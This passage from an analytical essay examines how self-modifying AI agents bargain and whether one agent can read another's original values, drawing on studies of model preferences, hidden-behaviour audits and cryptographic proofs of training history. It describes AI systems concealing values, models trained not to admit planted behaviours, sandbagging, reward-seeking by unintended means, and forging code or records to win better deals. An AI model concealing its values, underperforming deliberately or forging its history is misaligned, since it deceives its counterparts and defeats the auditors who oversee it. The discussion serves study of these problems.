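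The method also depends on which changes the players could have made. If they could turn themselves into agents that need some minimum share, the first step no longer has a single answer. Whenever the two minimums add up to 100 units, such as 50 each or 20 for A and 80 for B, neither player gains by changing its own minimum alone. The rule would have to choose among these splits, which is the problem A and B wanted a bargaining rule to solve.

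Another participant pointed out that how one player wants to modify itself depends on how the others modify themselves. This doesn't matter when there is a single good and a straight line is everyone's best choice, but with two goods it can make the method fail. Take Adsul and colleagues' market again, in which the two buyers have opposite tastes. In one equilibrium of the modification game, both buyers value the two goods equally, and each gets the one it originally preferred. Suppose the new rule always selects the equilibrium that matches the market outcome for the functions it reads. Before the rule reads them, the first buyer can adopt the values it falsely reported in the earlier example. In the matching equilibrium, both buyers now value the second good three times as much as the first, so the rule gives the second buyer those values too. The first buyer gains as much as it did by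 lying, and the second loses as much.

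## Treating a changed agent as if it had its original values

If B can find out that A's original utility function was √x, it doesn't have to accept the linear one that A has since adopted. Shlomi suggested to Kokotajlo that B should bargain with a modified agent as though it still had its original utility function, and with a successor agent as though it had its creator's. This is the *as-if-unmodified rule*. If A now values every unit equally, B still applies the Nash solution to √x and offers 33.3 units, which is what A would have received if it hadn't modified itself.

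Shlomi mentioned the idea in one sentence, in a list of problems he thought theorists still had to solve. He added that someone would need to work out how to handle uncertainty about how an agent's values had changed. He didn't prove that the rule works. A short proof exists, but its premises are harder to satisfy than they look.

### Why no later change can pay

Let u and v be the original utility functions of A and B, and let F(u, v) be the split their bargaining solution selects. Suppose A replaces u with another function, w, before the talks.

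1. B reads u in A's history, so the two sides apply the solution to u and v. The split is F(u, v).
2. If A had kept u, the split would also have been F(u, v).
3. A therefore gets the same number of units either way, and they are worth the same to it by u, by w or by any other standard.
4. After the talks, A acts to maximise w. Judged by u, this can't be better than acting to maximise u, and it will usually be worse.

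So A gains nothing by changing its utility function and may lose by it. This holds for any rule F, not only the Nash solution. It also holds for a series of changes. After A moves from u to w, it will judge a third function by w, but adopting that function won't change the split either.

The theorems of Gibbard and Hylland show that a rule can achieve little if it relies on the preferences people report. They don't apply here because the AI systems read each other's original utility functions instead of reporting preferences.

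Step 4 assumes that A judges a change by the utility function it has when it decides. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, proved that the option to self-modify is harmless for perfectly rational agents that foresee the effects and judge them by their current utility function. An agent that cared about how satisfied it would be afterwards might modify itself to be satisfied with any outcome, whatever B did. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) showed that the result also fails for agents that reason imperfectly. If such agents can modify themselves, their performance may deteriorate exponentially and their aims may drift from their original ones. B should therefore expect to meet some changed agents even if no change benefits the agent that makes it.

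The rule determines what A is owed, but B still needs A's current utility function to predict what A will do. In Miller and colleagues' example, the AGI altered itself so that it would want to keep its promise to Alice. If Alice treated it as unmodified in every respect, she would expect it to break the promise, and both would lose the benefit of the change. She should predict its behaviour from its new values and use its old ones only to decide how to divide the gains. The rule would also have to exempt some defensive changes. For example, *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* proposes that an agent adopt an extra goal so that others aim their threats at that goal.

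### Refusing an agent that cannot back down

The proof assumes that the talks end in the split the rule selects. Suppose A has made itself unable to accept less than 80 units. B can read A's original utility function, √x, in A's history and work out that the rule gives A 33.3 units. But if B only maximises its own units at that moment, it still concedes to A's demand.

If A can read only B's utility function, it will predict that B prefers 20 units to nothing, and it will make the change. Value reading on its own therefore makes the tactic safer for A. To deter A, B needs a policy of not conceding to agents that have changed in this way, even when conceding would bring it more units. A also has to learn of the policy before it changes. If it finds out afterwards, the policy comes too late to deter it, and both sides lose the deal.

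B doesn't have to refuse every time. The LessWrong page *Ultimatum game* describes a game in which one player proposes how to divide $10 and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. The responder is a robot whose code rejects anything below $9. The page recommends offering the robot $9 with a probability of at most 55%. The robot then gets at most $4.95 on average, slightly less than the $5 from an even split, so nobody has a reason to become such a robot. This extends a suggestion by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk, about how to respond to unfair offers, and Udell's tutor and pupil use the same method.

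The right probability for B to concede depends on A's original utility function. That function gives A a utility of 5.77 from 33.3 units and 8.94 from 80, so A gains nothing by changing it if B concedes with a probability just below 5.77/8.94, or about 64%. If B had wrongly assumed that A's original function was linear, it would have compared 80 units with an even split of 50 and conceded 62% of the time. The two probabilities are close here, but B's estimate of what A would have received without the change would have been 16.7 units too high.

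| B's policy towards an A that needs 80 units | A's expected utility by √x if it changes | B's expected units if A changes |
|---|---|---|
| Always concede | 8.94 | 20 |
| Concede 64% of the time | 5.72 | 12.8 |
| Never concede | 0 | 0 |

An unchanged A gets 5.77 and leaves B with 66.7 units, so B does well if conceding only 64% of the time, or never conceding, dissuades A from changing. Suppose every A would change if B always conceded. Conceding 64% of the time is then better for B than always conceding if it dissuades more than about 13% of As. Never conceding has to dissuade more than 30%, because B gets nothing from the As that still change.

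The milder policy is a weaker deterrent when A might meet other partners. Suppose A has to decide whether to change before it knows whom it will bargain with, and some possible partners always concede. If the rest never concede, A won't change once they make up more than about 36% of the partners it could meet. If the rest follow the milder policy and concede 64% of the time, they have to make up more than 98%. The milder policy removes almost exactly what A would gain from B, so even a few partners that always concede make the change worthwhile. If B refuses outright, it protects other bargainers as well as itself, but it bears the loss alone whenever A changes anyway.

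This doesn't prove that two capable agents would settle on such policies. B's policy is itself a commitment, and A might try to commit first, which would start the kind of race that a later section covers. According to *Ultimatum game*, nobody has derived a formal solution for two self-modifying agents of this kind from first principles.

The rule does at least give B a way to tell an exploitative demand from an ordinary one. Miller and colleagues suggest that an AGI might make itself hate giving in to blackmail, but they find blackmail hard to define. An opponent that insists on $80 out of $100 seems close to a blackmailer, but one that asks for $50 does not, and neither does a barista who won't hand over a latte until the customer pays $3.95. Under the as-if-unmodified rule, B resists a changed agent only when that agent demands more than it would have got with its original utility function.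 If A had made itself unable to accept less than 30 units, B could give it 33.3 and ignore the change.

### When the changed agent prefers no deal

Even if both sides want to follow the as-if-unmodified rule, the split it selects may be unacceptable to A under A's current values. If A now needs 80 units, it prefers no deal to the 33.3 that B offers. A bargaining solution normally excludes such outcomes, but this rule checks for them using A's original values, which no longer determine what A accepts.

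This matters less if A has only sent a delegate. If the delegate refuses 33.3 units and A can still recall it, A will want to, because 33.3 units are much better than none by A's own function. B can therefore refuse the delegate's demand and wait. If A has rewritten itself instead, no one on A's side still wants to accept 33.3 units.

The number of deals A and B lose depends on how far A's new minimum exceeds what it is owed. If A needs 40 units, B can remove A's gain from changing by conceding 91% of the time, and they lose one deal in eleven. If A needs 80, they lose more than one in three. This policy is reasonable if A changed to gain an advantage, but harder to defend if A's owner gave it a new job that can't start with fewer than 40 units and B mistook this for a ploy.

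### Which utility function counts as original

So far it has been obvious what A's original utility function was, since A had √x until the night before the talks. To apply the definition in other cases, B has to find a point in A's past at which nobody was yet thinking about bargaining, and then decide which later changes to disregard. It could use any of three tests:

- *Motive*: did anyone choose this function in order to get better deals?
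- *Cause*: does A have this function because of how bargaining partners respond to it, whether or not anyone intended that?
- *Date*: what was A's function on a fixed day, such as the day its developer first ran it?

If A rewrote itself last night to get 50 units, all three tests give √x. The next table lists four other ways A might have come to value every unit equally, and the number of units it would receive from B under each test. In each case the alternative is √x, either because A once had it or because A's maker has it.

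| How A came to value every unit equally | Motive | Cause | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its developer built it that way to win better deals | 33.3 | 33.3 | 50 |
| Its developer later trained it on practice negotiations | Disputed | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| It learned new uses for computing power | 50 | 50 | 33.3 |
| Its type survived because tough bargainers did well | 50 | 33.3 | 50 |

A company whose own utility function is √x might build A with a linear one because it expects A to win more units that way. A has never had another function, so the date test doesn't catch this. The other two tests point to the company's √x. A could object that it has never altered itself and shouldn't be penalized for its maker's choice. This objection has some force if A now keeps the units for its own purposes. But if B accepted it, any company could get around the rule by building a new agent instead of modifying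 an old one.

Motives are often mixed. The company may have chosen a straight line because it was simpler to specify, and also been pleased that it would help in negotiations. B could then ask whether the company would have made the same choice if no bargaining partner could ever see A's utility function. If so, the straight line counts as original. This lets B judge what caused the choice without having to guess which reason mattered more to the people involved.

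B can't infer a strategic motive from a difference between A and its maker alone. The review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes experiments in which people played bargaining games more fairly when they acted through a programmed agent. It also cites work in which delegation led to more selfish behaviour and even cheating. An agent may therefore be softer or tougher than its maker.

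The company's √x may not be the original function either. Its owners might have hired a bold manager because rivals would see how bold she was, much as the owners in the last section rewarded managers for sales. B would then have to look past the manager to the owners, and perhaps to why the owners have the preferences they do. Under the definition, B should stop at the first function that nobody chose to gain an advantage. But each step back requires older records and usually leads to something less like a utility function. A program may contain an explicit formula for what it maximises, but a board of directors that votes on each deal has no such formula, and its members may disagree about risk.

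Using the utility functions that each party had on a fixed date would end this. The date would have to be in the past, because announcing a future one would give everybody time to change first. If A was built after that date, B would have to use the utility function that A's makers had then. Nobody could have prepared for the choice of date, but the parties would also have to ignore every honest change made since.

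**Training on negotiation.** Suppose the company first builds a cautious A, whose utility for x units is √x, and then puts it through thousands of practice negotiations that reward it for each unit it wins. The training leaves A valuing every unit equally, which makes its utility function linear. Nobody chose that function, and the company may not know that A has it. The company will say it was teaching A a skill. B will reply that A's utility is linear because partners gave more to versions of A that behaved as if it were.

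The motive test is inconclusive, since the company wanted A to gain in bargaining but did not mean to change its values. The cause test supports B's position and seems the better guide here. If only deliberate changes counted, a company could avoid the rule by training for results and deliberately not checking what the training had done. Miceli-Barone and colleagues found a drop in honesty after training, which was a change in conduct rather than values, but it shows that a developer can get a tougher bargainer in ways it never specified. However, A may have had no settled attitude to risk before this training, in which case B would have to use the company's.

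A may have changed because it learned something, without any bargain in mind. Its function was √x because it had good uses for the first few units and poor ones for the rest. Then it discovered a better algorithm, and now the hundredth unit is as useful to it as the first. Under the motive and cause tests, the new linear function counts as original, and A gets 50 units. B would get 66.7 units under the date test, so it has a reason to dispute this result.

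Strictly speaking, A's values may not have changed. Miller and colleagues mention an AGI that wants one thing if a mathematical conjecture is true and another if it is false. Settling the conjecture changes what the AGI pursues but not its utility function. Similarly, A may always have wanted to solve certain problems and only later learned how much computing power helps. B should therefore combine A's original aims with A's current knowledge, rather than hold A to an old estimate of what a unit is worth.

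The proof covers only changes to utility functions, so A might still improve its position by changing its circumstances. Before the talks, for example, it could sign a contract to rent out spare computing power at a fixed price per unit. If each extra dollar is equally useful to A however much it earns, every unit is then worth the same to A, even though its values have not changed. B could extend the cause test to the contract, but it would then have to examine the reasons behind every business decision A has made.

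The kind of drift that Tětek and colleagues describe is harder to classify. If A's aims shift because it made mistakes while modifying itself, the change wasn't strategic, and the new aims pass both the motive and cause tests. A's developer might still object to the new aims, since it never wanted them. It may prefer that B bargain with A as though A still had the old ones, in which case the developer could side with B.

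**Evolved toughness.** A's toughness could have arisen without anyone planning it or training A to be tough. Heifetz and Segev (2004), in *The evolutionary role of toughness in bargaining*, use an evolutionary model like the one in the last section, in which bargainers differ in toughness. For a broad class of bargaining procedures, the population ends up moderately tough. Heifetz and Segev think this may help to explain why people overvalue what they already own and take a self-serving view of what is fair.

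Whether tough bargaining survives depends on the game and on what the players can see. In *On the evolutionary stability of 'tough' bargaining behaviour*, Poulsen (2003) found that tough behaviour can persist in a two-stage game in which both sides make demands, and that it may waste almost all the possible gains. In the ultimatum game, selection eliminates tough behaviour as long as the proposer can't directly observe that the responder has committed to rejecting low offers. Among AI systems that read each other's values, toughness would be easier to see and so more likely to spread.

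If companies keep copying whichever system got the best deals, A may be tough because it descends from systems that bargained hard. It has been tough since its first day, and nobody chose its values for advantage, so it passes the motive and date tests. B will object that it still gets a worse deal because A is tough. *Ultimatum game* limits its advice to cases where somebody designed the robot to be stubborn. A farmer shouldn't refuse a field's grain because the yield is unfairly low, since refusing it won't make fields yield more.

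A population of bargainers is unlike a field in this respect, even though nobody designed it. If B gives tough systems no more than others get, toughness stops being an advantage and companies stop copying it. B's policy can work without anyone foreseeing it, so it is reasonable for B to apply the cause test and use the payoff that the companies themselves care about, here √x. The drawback is that human bargainers might fail the same test. If Heifetz and Segev are right about where people's toughness comes from, B would also have to look past the values of A's human owners to the evolution that produced them, and evolution has no utility function for B to use.

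An agent formed by merging two others has two original utility functions. In Miller and colleagues' example, a paperclip AGI and a thumbtack AGI each agreed to value both goods equally so that they could trust one another. Merging can reduce what the agents get in a negotiation. Suppose that A, B and a third system, C, all value every unit equally and get nothing unless all three agree. The Nash solution gives each a third of the stock. If A and C merge and bargain as one agent, they get half between them, or a quarter each, and B gets the other half.

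Chae and Heidhues, in *Nash bargaining solution with coalitions and the joint bargaining paradox*, show that this holds generally under their extension of Nash's solution. Forming a coalition doesn't benefit its members in a pure bargaining problem, where nobody gets anything without everyone's consent, but it can in other problems.

Under the date test, B would again face two separate agents and receive 33.3 units instead of 50. B therefore wants the merged agent's current utility function to count, while the merged agent would prefer to be treated as unmodified. The motive for the merger favours B, because a merger that leaves its members with 16.7 fewer units in the talks was probably made for a reason other than bargaining advantage, such as trust. If the members could have gained from merging, as they can outside pure bargaining, B would have to examine their reasons more closely. The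 same question arises when an agent divides. Suppose A and B each expect 50 units, and A makes a copy of itself whose consent is also necessary. Counting the copy as a separate bargainer would raise A's side to 66.7 units, so the rule has to treat A and its copy as one bargainer.

The cause test comes closest to what the proof needs, which is a utility function that the prospect of a better deal did not influence. It is also the hardest to apply, because B has to know what A would have been like if nobody had responded to its values. Two agents can also both follow the rule but use different tests. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo imagines two AGIs that each modify themselves to punish bullying but define it slightly differently. One counts demanding more than the Nash solution gives as bullying, and the other uses a different bargaining solution as its standard. A dispute over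 which function is original could go the same way. An A that had learned new uses for computing power would ask for 50 units, and a B that relied on dates would think this was 16.7 units too many. If B then conceded only about 82% of the time, so that A gained nothing as measured by √x, they would lose nearly one deal in five although neither had tried to cheat.

### The cost to agents that changed innocently

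If B knows exactly why each agent's values changed, the rule doesn't harm innocent agents, because it treats their new values as original. B will rarely know this. Suppose that 10% of the systems B meets have learned to value every unit equally. The other 90% started with the utility function √x, can make the same change without giving anything up, and would do so for any gain. If B can't tell the two groups apart and applies the Nash solution to the average exponent, 0.55, each system gets 35.5 units. The imitators gain about 2 units by changing, while the innocent systems get 14.5 units less than the 50 they should have had.

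Better detection can make things worse for the few systems that B misjudges. Suppose that B detects half of all strategic changes and gives 50 units whenever it misses one. Offering 33.3 to those it catches is no longer enough, because A loses nothing when B catches it and gains when B doesn't. To deter A, B has to cut the offer to about 20 units. At a detection rate of 90%, an offer of 31.7 would be enough. At rates below about 18%, even offering nothing would not deter A. At the 50% rate, an innocent system that B wrongly classed as strategic would also get about 20 units instead of 50.

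When there are several goods, outdated values can also waste resources. Suppose A and B are dividing 100 units of computing power and 100 of storage, and both at first value a unit of computing power at 1 and a unit of storage at 3. They split both goods evenly, so each has a bundle worth 200. Then A's owner gives it new work, and A now values computing power at 3 and storage at 1. If B keeps using A's original utility function, A still gets half of each good. If they exchanged A's storage for B's computing power, each would have a bundle worth 300.

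B can allow this exchange without tempting either side to change its values for advantage. The two sides first use their original functions to fix a split, which either can insist on keeping. Then they use their current functions to look for swaps that both prefer. The first split was efficient by the original functions, so any swap that made A better off by its original function would make B worse off by B's, and B will refuse it as long as its own values haven't changed. If A adopted the new tastes only for advantage, it would end up with all the computing power, which is worth 100 by its original function, when it could have had 200.

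Swaps recover the waste, but they don't settle how much an innocent agent is owed, and they are impossible when there is only one good to divide. The agent's best protection is to prove why it changed. If some systems can do this, B will grow more suspicious of those that can't, just as it drew conclusions earlier when A refused to disclose its exponent. A system whose developer kept no record of its training would then get the terms meant for cheats, even if it changed innocently.

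## Whether the values of AI systems can be read

The as-if-unmodified rule is useful only if B can find out that A started with √x. A must have something close enough to a utility function for B to read, and B must be able to work out the function's curvature even if A or its developer tries to hide it. B must also know that the program and records it inspects are genuine. Most of the evidence on these points comes from language models. It is fairly encouraging about reading simple preferences that a model has no reason to hide, but much weaker about reading a system's history, which is needed to recover its original values.

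### Whether there is a utility function to read

Developers train a language model on text and then on ratings of its answers, rather than writing a utility function into it. Any preferences the model acquires lie somewhere in its billions of weights, the numbers adjusted during training. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether such models still choose as if they had a utility function. They compiled 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, then showed 23 models two at a time and asked which they would prefer. Because the answers varied, they asked repeatedly and swapped the order of the options.

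To turn the answers into numbers, the researchers gave each outcome a score that varies randomly around an average, and looked for the scores that best predicted the model's choices. A good fit means the model chooses roughly as though it had a single ranking. The fit was better for larger models, and in the largest, fewer than 1% of sets of three outcomes formed a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x.

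Mazeika and colleagues also offered the models gambles, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. An agent that maximises expected utility should value a gamble at the average score of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The more capable models came closer to doing this. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-scoring option more than 60% of the time.

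Later tests have been less favourable. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, point out that a formula can fit a fixed set of choices without predicting new ones. They took outcomes from the same collection, wrote seven versions of each, from least to most attractive, and kept 100 of these ladders after checks. They then compared every version with 30 other outcomes. A coherent model should never become less likely to choose an outcome over the same alternative as that outcome improves.

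GPT-5.4 met this standard in 41% of cases when it answered immediately and in 59% when it reasoned first. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini did better, at 54% and 74%, so reasoning first helped more than size did. Because a single dip from 50% to 48% counts as a failure, many of the failures may be minor. But a serious failure would matter in bargaining. If A would give up a favour for 40 units of computing power but not for 50, no utility function that rises with the number of units could describe A's preferences.

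Such inconsistencies could be random errors around one stable ranking, in which case B could average them out. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested this on seven models. If a model with one ranking and random errors usually picks x over y and y over z, it should pick x over z at least as often as it makes either of those choices. GPT-OSS 20B broke this rule when asked whom a runaway car should hit. It chose to hit a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favoured hitting the old woman rather than the athlete.

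In nearly every combination of model and task, violations like this were too common for one noisy ranking to explain. They persisted even when the wording and order of the questions stayed the same. A mixture of several rankings often predicted the choices better. For the moral dilemmas, the effective number of rankings ranged from 1 for Gemma 4 31B to nearly 5 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. Explaining some models' answers about which of two US cities has more people also took several rankings. Since that question has a correct answer, part of the mixture may reflect unreliable knowledge rather than conflicting values.

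For B, a mixture is harder to deal with than noise. Suppose A acts on √x in half of its decisions and on x in the other half. B could average the two exponents to 3/4 and give A 42.9 units, but A never acts on that exponent. B could instead average the two functions, but this requires a common scale, which utility functions don't have. Either way, B would be choosing how to represent A, and A could dispute the choice.

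The wording of a question, or the order of its options, can also change the preference a model shows. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) reports that some prompts activate a given preference and others suppress it. Prompts with decisive or judgmental words brought out stronger preferences than prompts with aesthetic or psychological words. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) covers 30 models' choices between short-term and long-term options. At horizons of one to five years, several model families often changed their answer when the two options swapped places. If A's developer could choose how to phrase the inspection's questions, it might be able to choose which preferences B saw.

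B only needs to know A's preferences over amounts of one good, though, not its views on parrots or moral dilemmas. Even an inconsistent model is likely to prefer more of that good to less.

### What choices reveal about curvature

B can watch A choose the larger of two numbers of units any number of times and still not know whether A's utility function is √x or x, so it can't tell whether A should get 33.3 units or 50.

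Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that preferences among sure outcomes do not determine the curvature of a utility function. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves a version of this for reward functions, the numerical scores that many AI systems learn to maximise over time. Even unlimited, error-free comparisons between sure outcomes give information only about their order. Choices between gambles determine the outcomes' utilities except for the zero point and unit, which do not affect the Nash solution.

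B should therefore ask A about gambles, such as whether it would prefer 30 units for certain or a coin toss for all 100. If A's utility function is √x, it takes the 30, since the toss is worth only as much to it as 25 units for certain, but if the function is x, it takes the toss. If B knows that the function is one of these two and that A answers sincerely, this one question is enough to tell which.

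A's mistakes could also reveal the curvature of its utility function. Suppose A picks the worse of two options more often when their utilities are close. If its utility is √x, 81 and 100 units differ in utility by 1, as do 1 and 4 units, so A should make mistakes equally often with either pair. If its utility is x, the differences are 19 and 3, so A should make far fewer mistakes between 81 and 100. Skalse and colleagues show that noisy choices can reveal more than perfect ones for this reason, but they warn that this depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. If A simply misreads large numbers more often than small ones, B will mistake the resulting errors for evidence of curvature.

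The scores in *Utility Engineering* depend on an assumption of this kind. When Mazeika and colleagues compared different quantities of a good, such as human lives, a logarithm, which is even more curved than √x, often fitted the scores very well. An agent with a logarithmic utility function would value a coin toss between 10 and 40 units at 20 units, compared with 22.5 for √x and 25 for a straight line.

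Direct tests with gambles suggest much less curvature in recent models. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing and a sure payment of between 5 and 15 tokens. The sure payment that a model valued as much as the gamble was 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6, which they treat as perfect indifference to risk. Both these results and those in *Utility Engineering* can be right, because the goods and models differ. But together they give B a reason to test gambles directly instead of inferring curvature from how often A chooses one sure outcome over another.

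An agent with the utility function √x would value this gamble at only 5 tokens. GPT-4.1's figure corresponds to an exponent of about 0.71, which would get it 41.6 of the 100 units when bargaining with a risk-neutral partner. If most future systems resemble GPT-5.6, they will split resources almost evenly under the Nash solution, and reading the curvature of each other's utility functions will change little.

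Among recent models, however, Claude Opus 5 was more averse to risk, and the sure payment it found as good as the gamble was less stable. That payment moved by 0.95 tokens when the options swapped places, and by 1.46 depending on whether the model saw all the sure payments together or one at a time. These figures measure spread, so they contradict the paper's text, which describes Opus 5 as the most stable model. A shift of 1.46 tokens, from 8 to 9.46, would raise a system's share under the Nash solution from about 43 units to 48.

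Relative caution may be easier to measure. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) reports that the order of models from bold to cautious stayed much the same across three tasks, but how strongly their beliefs about the situation affected their decisions was less consistent. B might therefore learn that A is more cautious than most systems but not whether A's exponent is 0.5 or 0.6, a difference worth about four units.

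**Values or mistakes.** Even a complete record of A's choices might not be enough to determine its values. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) divide an agent into a reward function and a *planner*, the process that turns the reward function into behaviour. They show that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner. In the simplest case, the planner produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward function is.

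A scientist would normally choose between explanations of the same behavior by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't work for inferring an agent's values, because some absurd explanations are among the simplest. One is that the agent wants only to do exactly what it does. Another is that it has the opposite of its apparent values and is as bad at pursuing them as it seems good at pursuing the apparent ones. This second explanation is about as simple as the sensible one, and an observer can rule it out only by making assumptions about how rational the agent is.

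The same ambiguity can affect A's share. A might value every unit equally but misjudge probabilities, acting as though a chance of p were only p². It would then value an even chance of 100 units at 25 units, just as it would if it had the utility function √x and judged probabilities correctly. The two explanations also predict the same value for every other gamble between a prize and nothing. But A should get 50 units if it values every unit equally, and 33.3 if its utility function is √x.

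A coin toss between 36 and 100 units would distinguish them. A values the toss at 64 units if its utility is √x, and at 52 if it misjudges probabilities. B could rule out this particular bias by asking about a greater variety of gambles, but Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that some other bias would still fit. Mikaelson and colleagues tested only even odds, and note that they didn't separate a model's attitude to risk from how much it values extra tokens. The Nash solution depends only on the combined effect, but it assumes that the agent maximises an expected value.

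B may learn even less from watching A at its ordinary work. Suppose every job A takes brings it either 40 units or none, with fixed odds. B can learn how much A values the job as a whole, but not how much of that value comes from each result. Skalse and colleagues prove that when rewards depend on results in this way, values learned in one environment may be wrong by any amount in another where the odds differ, as they could in a new negotiation.

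Armstrong and Mindermann wrote about machines that study human behaviour from outside. If B can instead look inside A and see how A handles probabilities, it might be able to tell a bias from a preference. But B would have to understand what it found, and A might have reason to make that difficult.

### Finding values that a system conceals

If A knows that its answers about gambles will determine its share, it can tell the same lie as before by answering every question as though its utility function were x. An indirect test might catch a system that hadn't prepared for it. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's choices implied a willingness to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They note that the model may deny valuing one country's people above another's if asked directly.

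They also looked for utilities inside the models by training *linear probes*, simple formulas that predict an outcome's score from a model's internal activity while it processes the outcome's description. In larger models, the probes' scores predicted choices almost as well as the original scores did. This suggests that the models represent something like utility internally. But the researchers trained the probes on the models' own answers, so a probe trained on a model that consistently lied might learn to predict the lies.

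Testing whether concealed values can be detected requires models whose hidden values the experimenter already knows. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes 56 such models, built from Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as always flattering the user, subtly favouring Russia's interests or opposing regulation of AI, and was trained not to admit to it. An investigating agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The audit succeeded if any guess was right.

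The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs using only ordinary conversation and in 58% with the best tool. A second model writes many different openings for this tool, and the model under investigation continues them as plain text rather than in its usual role as an assistant. The tool works without access to the weights.

Tools that examine the model's internal activity helped in some cases. One model opposed AI regulation only when discussing specific laws. The investigator found this in 1 of 16 runs using conversation and in 8 of 16 using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks internal activity into parts that people can label. But overall, these tools did worse than the best methods that only prompt the model, and they did not consistently improve results on models with stronger training against confession. On the hardest type of model, the average success rate across all tools was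 22%.

Sheshadri and colleagues also describe earlier exercises in which human teams looked for planted behaviours. In one, by Marks and colleagues (2025), three of four teams found that a model had a hidden aim of winning high ratings by unintended means. In another, by Taylor and colleagues, teams that could only question the models failed to identify the ones that deliberately underperformed. Sheshadri and colleagues used an automated investigator and tested mostly different behaviours, so their results don't show that access to a model's internal activity is unnecessary.

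Suppose B could detect strategic changes to A's utility function at the rates in *AuditBench*. As the last section explained, B would then have to offer less than 33.3 units to the agents it catches, to make up for those it misses. The offer that deters A is about 23 units at a detection rate of 58%, but only 1.5 units at 22%.

These rates could be too high or too low for A. B's task is easier in one respect, because B knows it is looking for curvature rather than any odd behaviour. But B can use only one estimate of A's exponent, while the investigator had ten guesses. Sheshadri and colleagues also planted each behaviour by brief, narrow training, which they point out may make it easier to find than one that developed gradually.

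These tools can also lead to false accusations. One of them alters a model's internal activity to make the model more honest, but models altered this way often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time on false leads. The investigator succeeded in only 22% of runs with this tool, fewer than with conversation alone. If B relied on such a confession, it might wrongly conclude that A had changed its values to gain an advantage.

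A second difficulty is that the tools often found relevant evidence that the investigator failed to use. For one model that cheated on programming problems, a tool identified features related to the format of such problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles. Better investigators should therefore get more from the same tools. A fixed set of 56 models can't show whether improved investigators would keep up with systems that were also getting better at hiding their values.

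### Checking that the program and its history are genuine

A might avoid the problem by writing a program that values every unit equally and showing B that source code while running a different program. Participants in online debates about bargaining between AIs have objected that, for this reason, source code proves nothing, and that more capable systems would also be better at forging it.

B can guard against faked code by insisting that the program it inspects is the one that receives the units and decides how to use them. A then can't show one program and act through another. But A could still send a delegate that sincerely values every unit equally, and B would not know who made it or why. Preventing faked code therefore makes the delegate's history more important.

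Cryptography could help B verify A's history. A developer can publish a *digest* of a file, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the file. If A's developer published a digest of A's weights each time it saved them, it couldn't later present a new version as an old one. B could then check that a version with the utility function √x existed on a given date, if the developer was willing to share that version.

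But the developer may not want to show a rival its weights. A *zero-knowledge proof* lets one party convince another that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) applies this to large language models, so that an auditor can check that a model with secret but fixed weights gets a particular result on given texts, without seeing the weights or repeating the computation.

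The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a broader scheme called ZkAudit. The developer first fixes the training data and the weights, then proves that the weights came from training on that data. Auditors can later ask for the result of any calculation on either. B could use this to ask how an earlier version of A answered a list of gambles. The developer couldn't substitute a bolder version for the test, although the proof wouldn't show that the answers were sincere.

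Other proofs cover the training steps between versions of a model. According to *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), an accepted proof establishes, except with negligible probability, that the developer used only permitted data, made every update in order and kept to the declared settings. The proof keeps the training examples secret. If the declared data excluded practice negotiations, B would know that this stage of A's training hadn't included any.

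Such proofs still take a lot of computation. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* explains that training is much harder to prove than a single answer, because it runs for a long time, each step depends on earlier ones, and many steps involve chance. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) describes VeriML, a 2021 system that supports six kinds of model, including linear regression, decision trees and neural networks. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) says that until very recently, people considered proofs impractical for training large neural networks. One newer method takes under a second to prove each update of a network with 10 million weights. The Llama model used in *AuditBench* has 70 billion weights, 7,000 times as many, and training takes many updates.

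Even if proofs took little computation, a proof about a set of weights wouldn't show that A is now running them. Some chips can sign a statement of which program they have loaded, a technique known as *hardware attestation*. But B would still have to trust the chip's maker and know that A wasn't also running something else on other chips. B might not trust a maker in A's country.

A larger gap is that these methods prove what a developer did, but not that it did nothing else. Suppose A's developer trains a cautious system and a bold one in parallel and publishes digests for both. When talks begin, it presents whichever system would win more, with a complete and genuine history. To rule this out, B would have to account for all the computing power the developer had used and all the systems it had trained.

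The training records alone also cannot show why someone made a change. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) describes training a small language model towards several chosen utility functions from a family that includes √x. If a developer used this method to give A a linear utility function, it could prove every step of the training, but B would still not know whether the developer wanted better deals or simply wanted A to be less cautious.

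Stolen records, like those in Kokotajlo's story of the French and Russian AGIs, might be more truthful than published ones, but a side that expected espionage could plant false ones. B could check part of a stolen history by taking one saved version of A, repeating the recorded training and seeing whether it produced the next version. A forger would have to make every step pass this test, which might take as much work as training the system. The test would not reveal records that B had failed to steal.

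### Reading one's own model and reading a rival's

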